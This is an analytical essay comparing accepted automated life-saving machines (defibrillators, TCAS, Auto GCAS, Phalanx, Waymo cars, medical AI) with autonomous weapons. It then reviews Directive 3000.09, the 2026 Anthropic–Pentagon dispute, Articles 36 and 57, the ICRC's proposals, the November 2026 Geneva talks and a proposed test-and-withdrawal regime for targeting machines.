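
### Defibrillators

An automated external defibrillator, the kind kept in stations and offices, treats cardiac arrest. A bystander sticks two pads on the patient's chest, and the machine decides from the heart's electrical rhythm whether a shock could help. On most models, the bystander then presses a button to deliver the shock, but the button works only if the machine has advised one. The bystander can therefore veto a shock but cannot order one. Fully automatic models deliver the shock themselves.

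Makers test automated external defibrillators (AEDs) on recorded heart rhythms that specialists have already classified. In use, the machines seldom advise a shock wrongly. *Clinical performance of AED shock advisory system with integrated Analyze Whilst Compressing* examined 3,144 decisions during the resuscitation of 285 patients. The machine recognised 94.9 per cent of the rhythms that needed a shock. It wrongly advised a shock for 0.3 per cent of flat rhythms, 0.7 per cent of other unsuitable rhythms and none of the normal ones.

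Specificity has to be very high when true cases are rare, as results for children show. In *Automated external defibrillator*, only 85 of 1,600 recordings, about 5 per cent, showed a rhythm that needed a shock. The defibrillator missed 9 of these and wrongly flagged 3 of the other 1,515, so 76 of its 79 flags (96 per cent) were right. A targeting system with the same sensitivity and specificity would be wrong about almost one in five of the people it flagged in the earlier example of a town where 1 per cent of people are combatants.

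An implanted defibrillator automatically shocks the heart when it beats too fast for too long. A doctor sets both limits in advance, and the patient normally has no chance to stop the shock. The device's authority rests on trials that measured deaths as well as how accurately it classified heart rhythms. In the MADIT-II trial, published in 2002, the implants saved lives. About 14 per cent of patients with one died over an average of 20 months, compared with 20 per cent of those without. Yet 13 per cent of the patients with implants received at least one wrong shock within two years, according to *Long-Term Complications Related to Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices*.

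*New Diseases Related to Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices (CIEDs)* reports that patients in MADIT-II who received a wrong shock from their implanted defibrillator had twice the risk of death, though their other heart problems may explain part of this. Doctors have since made wrong shocks rarer, partly by setting devices to wait longer before firing. *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks* cites a later study with a rate of 1.9 per cent a year. *Implantable Cardioverter‐Defibrillators in Children* reports that 22 per cent of patients had received wrong shocks. These fell quickly after doctors changed the settings, and the devices still detected dangerous rhythms.

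This record does not carry over to new designs. A defibrillator with its wire outside the heart and veins wrongly shocked 7.1 per cent of patients in their first year, according to *Real-World Experience With the Extravascular Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Through 1 Year*.

### Why pilots obey a machine over a controller

Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which tells one crew to climb and the other to descend if two aircraft are about to collide. The pilots usually fly the manoeuvre by hand, but the system has authority over the decision, because they must follow its instruction even if an air traffic controller tells them to do the opposite.

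This rule became clear only after 71 people died in a mid-air collision. On 1 July 2002 a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo plane were approaching each other at the same height near Überlingen in southern Germany. According to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, the German air accident bureau, one controller in Zurich was working at two stations while his colleague rested. The phone lines in Zurich had failed, so a controller in Karlsruhe who had seen the danger could not reach him.

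Forty-three seconds before the collision, the controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew followed the TCAS instruction. The Tupolev's crew kept following the controller, although a copilot questioned the descent twice, and both aircraft descended until they hit each other.

The Tupolev's manual forbade manoeuvres against a TCAS instruction, but it also called air traffic control the basic system for avoiding collisions. The investigators recommended that pilots follow TCAS whatever a controller says, unless doing so would be too dangerous. According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, the European air traffic agency Eurocontrol says TCAS instructions outrank everything except fundamentals such as avoiding the ground. This allows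 broken-leg exceptions, but only of kinds the rule names in advance.

The main reason to obey TCAS over a controller is coordination, since one accident is little evidence that TCAS makes fewer errors. Each instruction is safe because the other aircraft receives the opposite one, and a controller who doesn't know what instructions TCAS has given can't keep them coordinated. Even a controller with better judgment could cause a collision by overruling one of them.

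### Taking the controls from a pilot

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they become disoriented, fixate on a target or faint in a tight turn. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System pulls the aircraft up when a crash is imminent.

Engineers flight-tested the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) before the Air Force began fitting it to F-16s in September 2014. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, and estimates that it can prevent 98 per cent of ground collisions. The manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, counts 13 pilots and 12 aircraft in *Auto GCAS*. Both organisations have an interest in a good result, but investigators can check a reported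 rescue against the aircraft's recorded path.

The system takes over only when necessary, which Air Combat Command lists as a design requirement, and pilots can override it, according to Defence Blog. Like a weapon that fires unless somebody stops it, the system acts if the person does nothing, but here that saves an unconscious pilot's life.

### Guns that defend ships

The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun in service since 1980, is a ship's last defence against missiles. In automatic mode it searches for fast objects, determines whether they threaten the ship and fires without human approval. The crew choose when to switch that mode on and can stop the gun, though they may have only seconds to do so when a missile is approaching.

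Keeping people in charge also has dangers. In 1987, two Iraqi missiles hit the frigate USS *Stark* and killed 37 sailors. The crew had not set the ship's Phalanx anti-missile gun to fire automatically, so it could not fire without an order. Automatic fire might have saved the sailors, but it might also have failed.

The Phalanx gun has also hit friendly ships and aircraft. In 1991, the battleship USS *Missouri* released chaff, a cloud of radar-reflecting material, to confuse a missile. A Phalanx in automatic mode on USS *Jarrett* fired at the chaff and hit the *Missouri*. In a 1996 exercise, a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American aircraft that was towing a target, after an officer gave the order to fire too early. Both crew members survived. There have been too few of these accidents, and too few successes against real missiles, to estimate an error rate. Navies have accepted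 the gun because of its results in trials against targets and because they might lose the ship without it.

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars face a much wider range of situations and have by far the largest record. The taxi company Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. Over the same distance on comparable streets, human drivers would have had about 58 crashes causing serious injury or death. Waymo's cars had 3, or 95 per cent fewer. They also had 82 per cent fewer crashes causing any injury and 93 per cent fewer that injured pedestrians.

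Independent researchers have found a smaller but still large advantage. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, an American road safety institute funded by insurers, covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police than human drivers did, and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes. In San Francisco the first reduction was only 35 per cent, and in Austin the cars crashed 4 per cent more often than people, though they drove few miles there.

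These comparisons have several limits:

- **Deaths:** Waymo says it has not driven far enough to compare death rates.
- **Roads and weather:** its figures leave out motorways and contain almost no snow.
- **Drivers:** the human average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so beating it does not show that the car is safer than a sober, attentive driver.
- **Other companies:** they do not publish their driverless mileage, so nobody outside can calculate their crash rates.
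- **Other harms:** a crash count misses cases like the Waymo that blocked an ambulance near a mass shooting in Austin, which the Dallas Observer (2026) describes.

The cars can also share a flaw that barely affects the average. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because cars were driving past school buses stopped with their red lights flashing. In one case, a car paused and then drove on while a pupil was crossing. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the known violations happened after the company said it had updated every car, and that the US road safety regulator is now investigating whether the fix worked. Regulators could find the pattern because school districts recorded the violations and complained.

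Waymo also considers whether cheap rides could increase traffic enough to cancel the benefit. Its cars have 82 per cent fewer injury crashes per mile, so they would have to drive more than five miles for every human mile they replaced before such crashes increased. Waymo's own threshold, a rise of more than 80 per cent in total mileage, is therefore too low. People are unlikely to increase their travel fivefold, but the armies in Gaza and Iran did multiply their strikes.

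Remote staff can give a Waymo car information in ambiguous situations, which the company describes as part of the design. Waymo's safety record therefore comes from cars with human help available, and would not necessarily hold for a drone with no link to an operator.

### Medical AI without a clinician

Most medical AI still only advises. An early exception was IDx-DR, which US regulators authorised in 2018 to screen people with diabetes for an eye disease that can blind them, without a clinician interpreting the pictures. In the trial before authorisation, it detected 87 per cent of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 91 per cent of the rest. It decides who should see a specialist, so its mistakes can lead to blindness but are unlikely to kill.

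In January 2026 Utah announced a trial in which software from Doctronic renews some prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the software acts alone. Insulin pumps that adjust their own doses come closer to making life-and-death decisions, because a large overdose can kill.

### Comparing the cases

The table sets these machines beside two military uses that remain disputed.

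| Use | Time to decide | Range of situations | Ground truth | Do the people at risk benefit or consent? | Does an opponent try to deceive it? | When do errors come to light? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| External defibrillator | Seconds | One signal from one patient | Good: a stored recording | They benefit but are unconscious | No | When somebody reviews the recording |
| Implanted defibrillator | Seconds | One signal from one patient | Good: a stored recording | Both | No | At once for a wrong shock |
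| Aircraft collision avoidance | Under a minute | Heights and courses of nearby aircraft | Good: recorded flight paths | They benefit, and passengers chose to fly | No | Almost at once |
| Ground-collision avoidance | Seconds | One aircraft and the terrain | Good: a recorded flight path | The pilot benefits and can override it | Not usually | Almost at once |
| Ship-defence gun | Seconds | Fast objects near a ship | Fairly good | The crew benefit, but people in nearby aircraft may not | Yes | Soon, if it hits a friend |
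| Driverless car | Often under a second | Very wide, on mapped streets | Good for crashes, poorer for near misses | Riders do both; others on the road benefit without being asked | Rarely | At once for crashes, later for patterns |
| Eye screening | Days or weeks | One kind of picture | Good: specialists can examine the eye | Both | No | Sometimes months later |
| Attacking vehicles away from civilians | Minutes to hours | Moderate | Fair: wrecks remain, but not always the facts | No | Yes | Sometimes |
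| Attacking chosen people in a city | Minutes to weeks | Very wide | Poor and often disputed | Neither, unless it spares civilians whom soldiers would have killed | Yes | Perhaps never |

People often delegate decisions to machines because the decisions are urgent, but they also delegate eye screening, which can wait. The task doesn't have to be narrow either, since driverless cars do a very broad one. But people have needed more evidence for broader tasks. Engineers can test a defibrillator on a library of recorded heart rhythms, while the case for driverless cars depends on tens of millions of miles in traffic.

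The accepted machines share two other features. Somebody can usually find out whether the machine was right, and most of the people it might wrongly harm are safer because it exists. Ship-defence guns fit the second feature least well, but they normally fire at targets with nobody inside, and a ship on the open sea usually has few strangers nearby.

These conditions correspond to premises of the argument from accuracy. Nobody can establish that the machine errs less often than a person without good ground truth. The machine's advantage is more likely to last if it has no opponent. When there is little time to decide, a person can add little to the machine's judgment. And when the people at risk share the benefit, it is harder to accuse the army or company of trading their lives for someone else's.

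An automated system can be unsafe even when its task is narrow, nobody is trying to deceive it, and it is meant to benefit the people whose lives depend on it. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, after software meant to help control the aircraft repeatedly pushed their noses down. The software met all three conditions, but it relied on a single sensor, which gave false readings, and Boeing had not properly told pilots about the software.

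### Three military uses

Intercepting missiles comes closest to the accepted cases, because waiting for a human check can get everyone aboard a ship killed, and the target is a machine. The main danger is that the weapon will mistake a friendly or civilian aircraft for a missile, as Patriot batteries did in Iraq. Automatic fire is therefore easier to justify on a warship under attack in empty waters than beside a busy air route, and commanders can switch it off when the threat has passed.

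Automated attacks on vehicles in an area without civilians are a harder case. Sensors can recognise a tank's shape, and engineers can test the software on captured tanks. But the enemy will disguise real tanks and build decoys, and the tank crews gain nothing from the weapon's accuracy. The crews may also be trying to surrender, which a system that recognises only vehicles would not detect.

Most of the protection comes from a human judgment, made before launch, that the area is "without civilians". That judgment can go out of date within an hour if a family drives in to escape the shelling. The case for delegation is reasonable for a short attack on heavy military vehicles in an area that somebody is still watching. It is much weaker for trucks and cars, or for a drone that patrols the area for days after the last check.

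Choosing individual people in a city as targets has almost none of the features that made the other delegations acceptable. Who counts as a combatant is often disputed, and the army may never learn that it killed the wrong man. A person often has time to examine separate evidence, so urgency seldom justifies leaving people out of the decision. Someone who planted a bomb a minute ago is an exception, but that exception doesn't justify a system for marking thousands of suspects.

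Civilians in the city would benefit from a weapon that is more accurate than soldiers, just as pedestrians benefit from a safer car. But they would have only the army's word that the weapon is more accurate, whereas pedestrians can rely on a public record of injuries.

### Is acceptance only habit?

A critic may say that people accept these machines because they are used to them, and would get used to autonomous weapons too. Habit does explain some of this acceptance. Heller's example of the torpedo shows that people can fail to question the morality of a weapon simply because it is old.

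But acceptance has also changed with the evidence. Pilots could defer to a controller until the Überlingen collision showed how dangerous that could be. Doctors changed the settings of implants that gave too many unnecessary shocks, and regulators re-examined Waymo's fix for its cars' behavior around school buses even though its overall record was excellent. People also withdraw acceptance. Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*, notes that Waymo's competitor Cruise shut down partly because of how it dealt with regulators after one of its cars hit a pedestrian in 2023, even though another vehicle had hit the person first.

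People's acceptance of a machine proves little, but the reasons they could give for it can be checked. An army that wants the same trust would have to offer comparable reasons, including a record that outsiders can examine and a way for others to revoke its permission.

### Can saving be compared with killing?

Because a weapon, unlike a defibrillator, may be meant to kill, some people think that no record of saving lives can bear on a decision to kill. They are right that such a record cannot show that killing somebody is justified. That depends on whether the war is just and on what the person is doing, however accurately a machine identifies combatants.

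The comparison is still useful for the narrower question of when people have good grounds to trust a machine's judgment of the facts. Saving is also harder to separate from killing than it seems. A car that brakes for one pedestrian may hit another, and a missile interceptor saves a ship by destroying something that might turn out to be an airliner.

The difference between the two does affect how sure the machine has to be. Suppose that failing to shock a deadly rhythm is fifty times as bad as giving an unnecessary shock. The device should act whenever the chance of a deadly rhythm exceeds about 2 per cent, whereas the threshold for firing at the man on the roof could be as high as 95 per cent. A machine that is easily good enough to trust with the shock could therefore still be far from good enough to trust with the gun.

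The patient has also usually agreed to the implant, or would want the shock if he could be asked. Nobody can presume that a roofer agrees to a small risk of being shot so that an army can find its enemies faster. He might accept a weapon that made his own death less likely, but only after seeing evidence that it did so in neighborhoods like his.

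## Rules for weapons that choose targets

No treaty in force deals specifically with autonomous weapons, and none of the main public rules sets a minimum accuracy for attacks by such weapons. Armies must follow the general law of war and whatever policy their government has adopted. The United States has published one of the most detailed policies, which became the subject of a political fight in 2026.

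### What Directive 3000.09 demands

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, treats a weapon as autonomous if it can select and engage targets by itself once activated, even if an operator can override it. A weapon that only homes in on a target a person has picked is semi-autonomous, even if that target is a particular group, such as one formation of tanks. A drone sent to destroy any tank of a given model is autonomous because nobody has chosen which tanks it will hit.

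The directive bans no type of autonomous weapon. It mainly requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate", and Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping ambiguities from the 2012 version. A person need not approve each attack to meet this requirement. A commander who studied the area, chose the kind of target and set a time limit could claim to have exercised appropriate judgment, even though the weapon chose whom to attack.

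Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before engineers begin formal development. Senior officials must approve it again before troops use it. They must verify that the weapon will finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or request instructions. They must also verify that it has been tested in realistic conditions, including against possible enemy countermeasures, and that somebody will monitor changes in its surroundings and data. The weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets, environment or expected countermeasures later change substantially. On paper, these requirements address distribution shift well.

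The main exemption from the senior review covers supervised weapons that defend ships, bases or vehicles by attacking objects such as incoming missiles. The case for automation is also strongest for these weapons. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

The directive gives no error rate or minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, though an under secretary oversees the setting of those thresholds. It requires designers to minimise failures, but defines this as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". An unintended engagement is an attack on people or objects that commanders did not mean to target, and this definition could miss some terrible mistakes. If an autonomous weapon had received the outdated record of the school in Minab and destroyed the building at those coordinates, it would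 have worked as designed and hit the object its commander intended, although reviewers might still class the deaths as unacceptable collateral damage.

Systems that only recommend targets also escape the senior review. Under the directive, a weapon doesn't count as autonomous just because software finds, identifies and ranks its targets, as long as an operator keeps control over which ones to attack. An officer who clicks "accept" every few seconds formally has that control. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole chain from detection to strike as a weapon system, which would close much of this loophole.

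Outsiders cannot tell how strict the reviews are. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo one. In 2023 the Pentagon would not discuss the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*.

### The order to rewrite it

On 5 June 2026 President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and told it to review the text every year. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also for rigorous testing and an intact chain of command. Annual reviews suit a technology that changes this quickly, but they also give officials a chance each year to loosen the rules.

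A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a hasty rewrite could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also warned that an enemy would have a reason to trick an American weapon into killing civilians in an allied country, because that country might then close its bases to US forces. Error rates from ordinary tests would not reveal this danger. Gallego asked whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had any staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm.

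The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to write the review process into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the committee's draft of the annual defence bill would require weapons to let operators intervene and to keep records of how they selected targets. The draft would also set up a repository for failures and near misses, and bar AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. The House committee's version left more to the Pentagon. The Senate draft relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that the weapons work, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds.

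Commentators disagreed about what to change. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favoured updating the definitions. As the deadline arrived in early September, *Trump’s AI mandate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article, argued that definitions would not be enough and that human control had to be built into the weapons. The Pentagon was also reorganising to use more autonomous weapons. In October Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and two months later an internal memo set near-term deadlines for creating it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

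### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In January 2026 Hegseth ordered a policy that would make AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, whose model Claude the military was already using, refused to drop its contract's limits on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the leading models of the time were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons and would put soldiers and civilians at risk, though the company did not reject such weapons in principle.

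The Pentagon rejected the limits on 27 February. It then labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label it had never given an American company, according to Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School*. Anthropic sued, and the military kept using Claude during a six-month phase-out. The Pentagon said that it did not want weapons that operated without any human involvement, but that a supplier should not decide which lawful uses to allow. In June the White House made a similar position general policy. Its memorandum tells agencies to ensure that no company can block or disable an AI system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval.

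This answer addresses who has the authority to decide, but not the claim about reliability. It is still a serious answer, because a commander cannot rely on a weapon that its maker might switch off during a battle, and voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. But permission for "any lawful use" protects civilians only as well as the law does, and the law sets no minimum reliability.

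Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) calls the Pentagon's rejection of Anthropic's limits a clear sign that the Pentagon is unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. The rejection alone is weak evidence for that, because the Pentagon could refuse a supplier's limits and still enforce its own. Anthropic knows more than the Pentagon about how its models fail, but it also has a reputation to protect. Tests by someone independent of both would have been a better way to settle whether the models were reliable enough.

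### The duty to review new weapons

The main international duty to examine a weapon before using it comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol, but Directive 3000.09 requires legal reviews of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

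Reviewers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether soldiers can direct it at a specific military objective and limit its effects. Accuracy matters mostly to the last question. A drone that confuses ambulances with armoured cars should fail a review for use in a town, but might pass one for use against warships on the open sea. Article 36 does not require reviewers to compare the drone with soldiers. A weapon that makes more mistakes than soldiers do could therefore pass, and being more accurate than a badly trained army would not by itself make a weapon lawful.

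Frequent software updates make these reviews harder, because the protocol does not specify how large an update must be for a targeting model to count as a new weapon. The protocol also does not require states to publish their reviews, and no international body checks them, so a government can approve its own weapon in secret.

### Could the law require the more accurate machine?

Article 57 of the same protocol sets out the duty to take precautions in attack. Those who plan or decide on an attack must:

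- do everything feasible to verify that the target is a lawful one;
- take all feasible precautions in choosing the means and methods of attack, so as to avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians;
- refrain from an attack if they expect excessive civilian harm, and cancel or suspend it if this becomes apparent later or the target turns out to be unlawful;
- warn civilians in advance of attacks that may affect them, unless circumstances do not permit it;
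- choose the target that endangers civilians least, if several would give a similar military advantage.

Much of this duty binds the United States too, as customary law. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including military ones.

The second item on that list supports an argument for delegation. Suppose a commander has both soldiers and autonomous drones available for an attack, and good evidence that the drones would kill fewer civilians. If she sends the soldiers, she chooses the option she expects to do more harm, so the law would seem to require the drones. Lawyers had a similar debate about guided bombs. They usually concluded that armies have no general duty to use them, but that a commander may have to if she has them available and they would spare civilians without giving up much military advantage.

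One reply is that the duty covers only what is feasible. An army does not have to buy the drones, and a commander may keep a few in reserve for a harder attack later. This gives an army that wants to avoid the duty an odd reason not to own the better weapon, but the law treats guided bombs the same way.

Another reply is that Article 57 is about harm to civilians, which depends on more than correct identification. Suppose soldiers with rifles make 30 errors in 1,000 engagements, each killing one civilian, and hit no bystanders. Drones make only 10 such errors in the same number of engagements, but their explosives also kill a bystander in one engagement out of 25. The drones then kill 50 civilians and the soldiers 30, but a commander who compared only misidentification rates would choose the drones.

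The duty to choose less harmful means also does not settle who should have authority to decide. If the drones would do less harm with an officer able to refuse each attack, the same duty favours keeping the officer. Somebody must also be able to cancel an attack. A commander who has lost contact with a drone cannot cancel its attack when an ambulance arrives, so the drone would have to recognise the change itself. It would also have to recognise wounded or surrendering fighters, whom the law protects. A machine could identify every combatant correctly and still commit unlawful attacks by shooting those with their hands up.

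These replies narrow the argument without defeating it. Article 57 could one day require an army to use a machine if the army already owns it and has tested it, could use the same munitions with soldiers or the machine, and would not get better results by having a person work with the machine. Under the same article, a commander who can send soldiers must not send the machine if she expects it to kill more civilians than they would for the same military result, however well it performed on a test range.

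### What the Red Cross and the United States want

In May 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called on states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It would allow other autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, and only in places without civilians, for a limited time, over a limited area and with a person able to intervene.

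The ban on unpredictable weapons is partly an objection to relying on average error rates. If a model's errors tend to occur together, a commander could know its average error rate precisely and still have little idea how many errors it would make on a given day. Better testing could in principle satisfy the requirement for predictability.

The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would apply however accurate the weapons became. It would have ruled out the drones that killed Russian soldiers near Bakhmut in 2024, and it would also rule out a weapon that cleared buildings with fewer civilian deaths than soldiers cause. Someone who accepts the ICRC's position has to accept the additional civilian deaths or doubt that such a weapon will exist.

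The United States stresses the benefits that such a ban might prevent. The White House counts "precise operations that minimize harm to civilians" among the benefits of military AI. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks in Geneva, the US government listed examples such as munitions that disarm themselves, software that helps commanders see where civilians are, and robots that do not have to fire at once to protect themselves. Most of these examples do not depend on letting a machine choose targets. A bomb that disarms itself can protect civilians whether a person or a machine chose its target, and a map of where civilians are is just as useful to an officer who makes the final decision.

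### The Geneva conference of November 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has separate protocols on weapons such as blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Their review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

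Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol, according to the legal news service Jurist. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding agreement. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that the law of war already covers these weapons.

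The proposal shrank over the week. The table follows Løvold's (2026) account in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*.

| When | What the text proposed |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
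| Saturday, about 2 a.m. | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3.30 a.m. | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of prohibitions until both were removed. A group of government experts will now draft the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The original proposal made 2028 the deadline for a binding protocol.

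Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward", but the ICRC regretted it. Løvold thinks states that want binding rules will now have to pursue them elsewhere, as others did to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States and Russia joined neither treaty. A treaty made the same way might discourage other countries from using autonomous weapons, but it would not bind two of the armies most likely to use them.

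The law of war already applies to weapons that choose targets, as Russia argues, but it does not specify how an army should show that such a weapon can comply with the law or would do better than people.

### What a test for handing over the decision would need

An army that wanted to base delegation on evidence would have to settle at least six matters before testing. The table shows how far the existing rules and the ICRC's proposals deal with them.

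| What the test must specify | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Articles 36 and 57 | ICRC proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who the machine must beat | Nothing | Other feasible means of attack | Nothing |
| By how much, and how surely | "Sufficient confidence", with no figures | Nothing | Nothing |
| Where and when it may operate | Limits on time, area and approved uses | The uses that reviewers considered | Strict limits on targets, time and place |
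| The worst harm it could do | A duty to minimise the consequences of failure, but no cap | A limit on expected harm in each attack | Limits on scale, but no figure |
| Who tests it | The Pentagon's own testers | The state itself | Nothing |
| Who withdraws its authority | New review after major changes, but no trigger for poor results | A duty to cancel unlawful attacks | A person able to switch it off |

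Testers should compare a weapon that chooses targets with the best alternative the army could realistically use, given the same information, munitions and time. That alternative may include an officer with a veto. Testers should count civilian deaths per mission as well as errors per attack.

Next, the army has to decide how much better the machine must be. Someone who gives weight to dignity or responsibility will ask for a large margin, but testing cannot determine its size. Suppose the army requires the machine to make at most half as many errors as people. In a trial of 1,000 engagements each, people make 30 errors and the machine makes 10. The machine's error rate is a third of theirs, but with so few errors, the 95 per cent confidence interval for that ratio runs from about 0.16 to 0.68. The trial therefore shows that the machine is better, but not that it meets the army's requirement.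 At the same error rates, each side would need about 3,100 engagements to bring the upper end of the interval below one half, and more if errors are correlated.

A permit should list the terrain, weather, targets and enemy countermeasures that the trial covered, and give expiry dates for the test results and the target data. Directive 3000.09 comes closest to providing this. The permit should also name a person to confirm, on the day the weapon is used, that the conditions still hold.

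Because no practical number of trials can rule out a rare disaster, the permit also has to cap how many of the weapons are in use at once and how many shots each can fire. The army should set these limits before the fighting starts, when there is less pressure to raise them.

The testers should not answer to the company that sells the weapon or to the command that wants it. The Pentagon's operational testing office is separate from the services that buy weapons, but it is still part of the department that will use them. Outside experts with security clearance could check its results without revealing secrets to an enemy. The incident repository in the Senate draft would help them if they had access to it.

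Finally, somebody must have the duty to withdraw the machine's authority under a rule fixed in advance. Suppose a weapon earned its permit with an error rate of 1 per cent, and the army suspends it if at least 4 of the next 100 strikes are wrong. If the error rate were still 1 per cent, the chance of suspension would be about 2 per cent. If it had risen to 5 per cent, the chance would be about three in four. An official outside the unit should decide when to restore the permit, because the unit will want its weapon back. The rule works only if investigators can establish whom each strike killed. Where they cannot, the army will not know when to withdraw the machine's authority, which is a strong reason not to grant it there.
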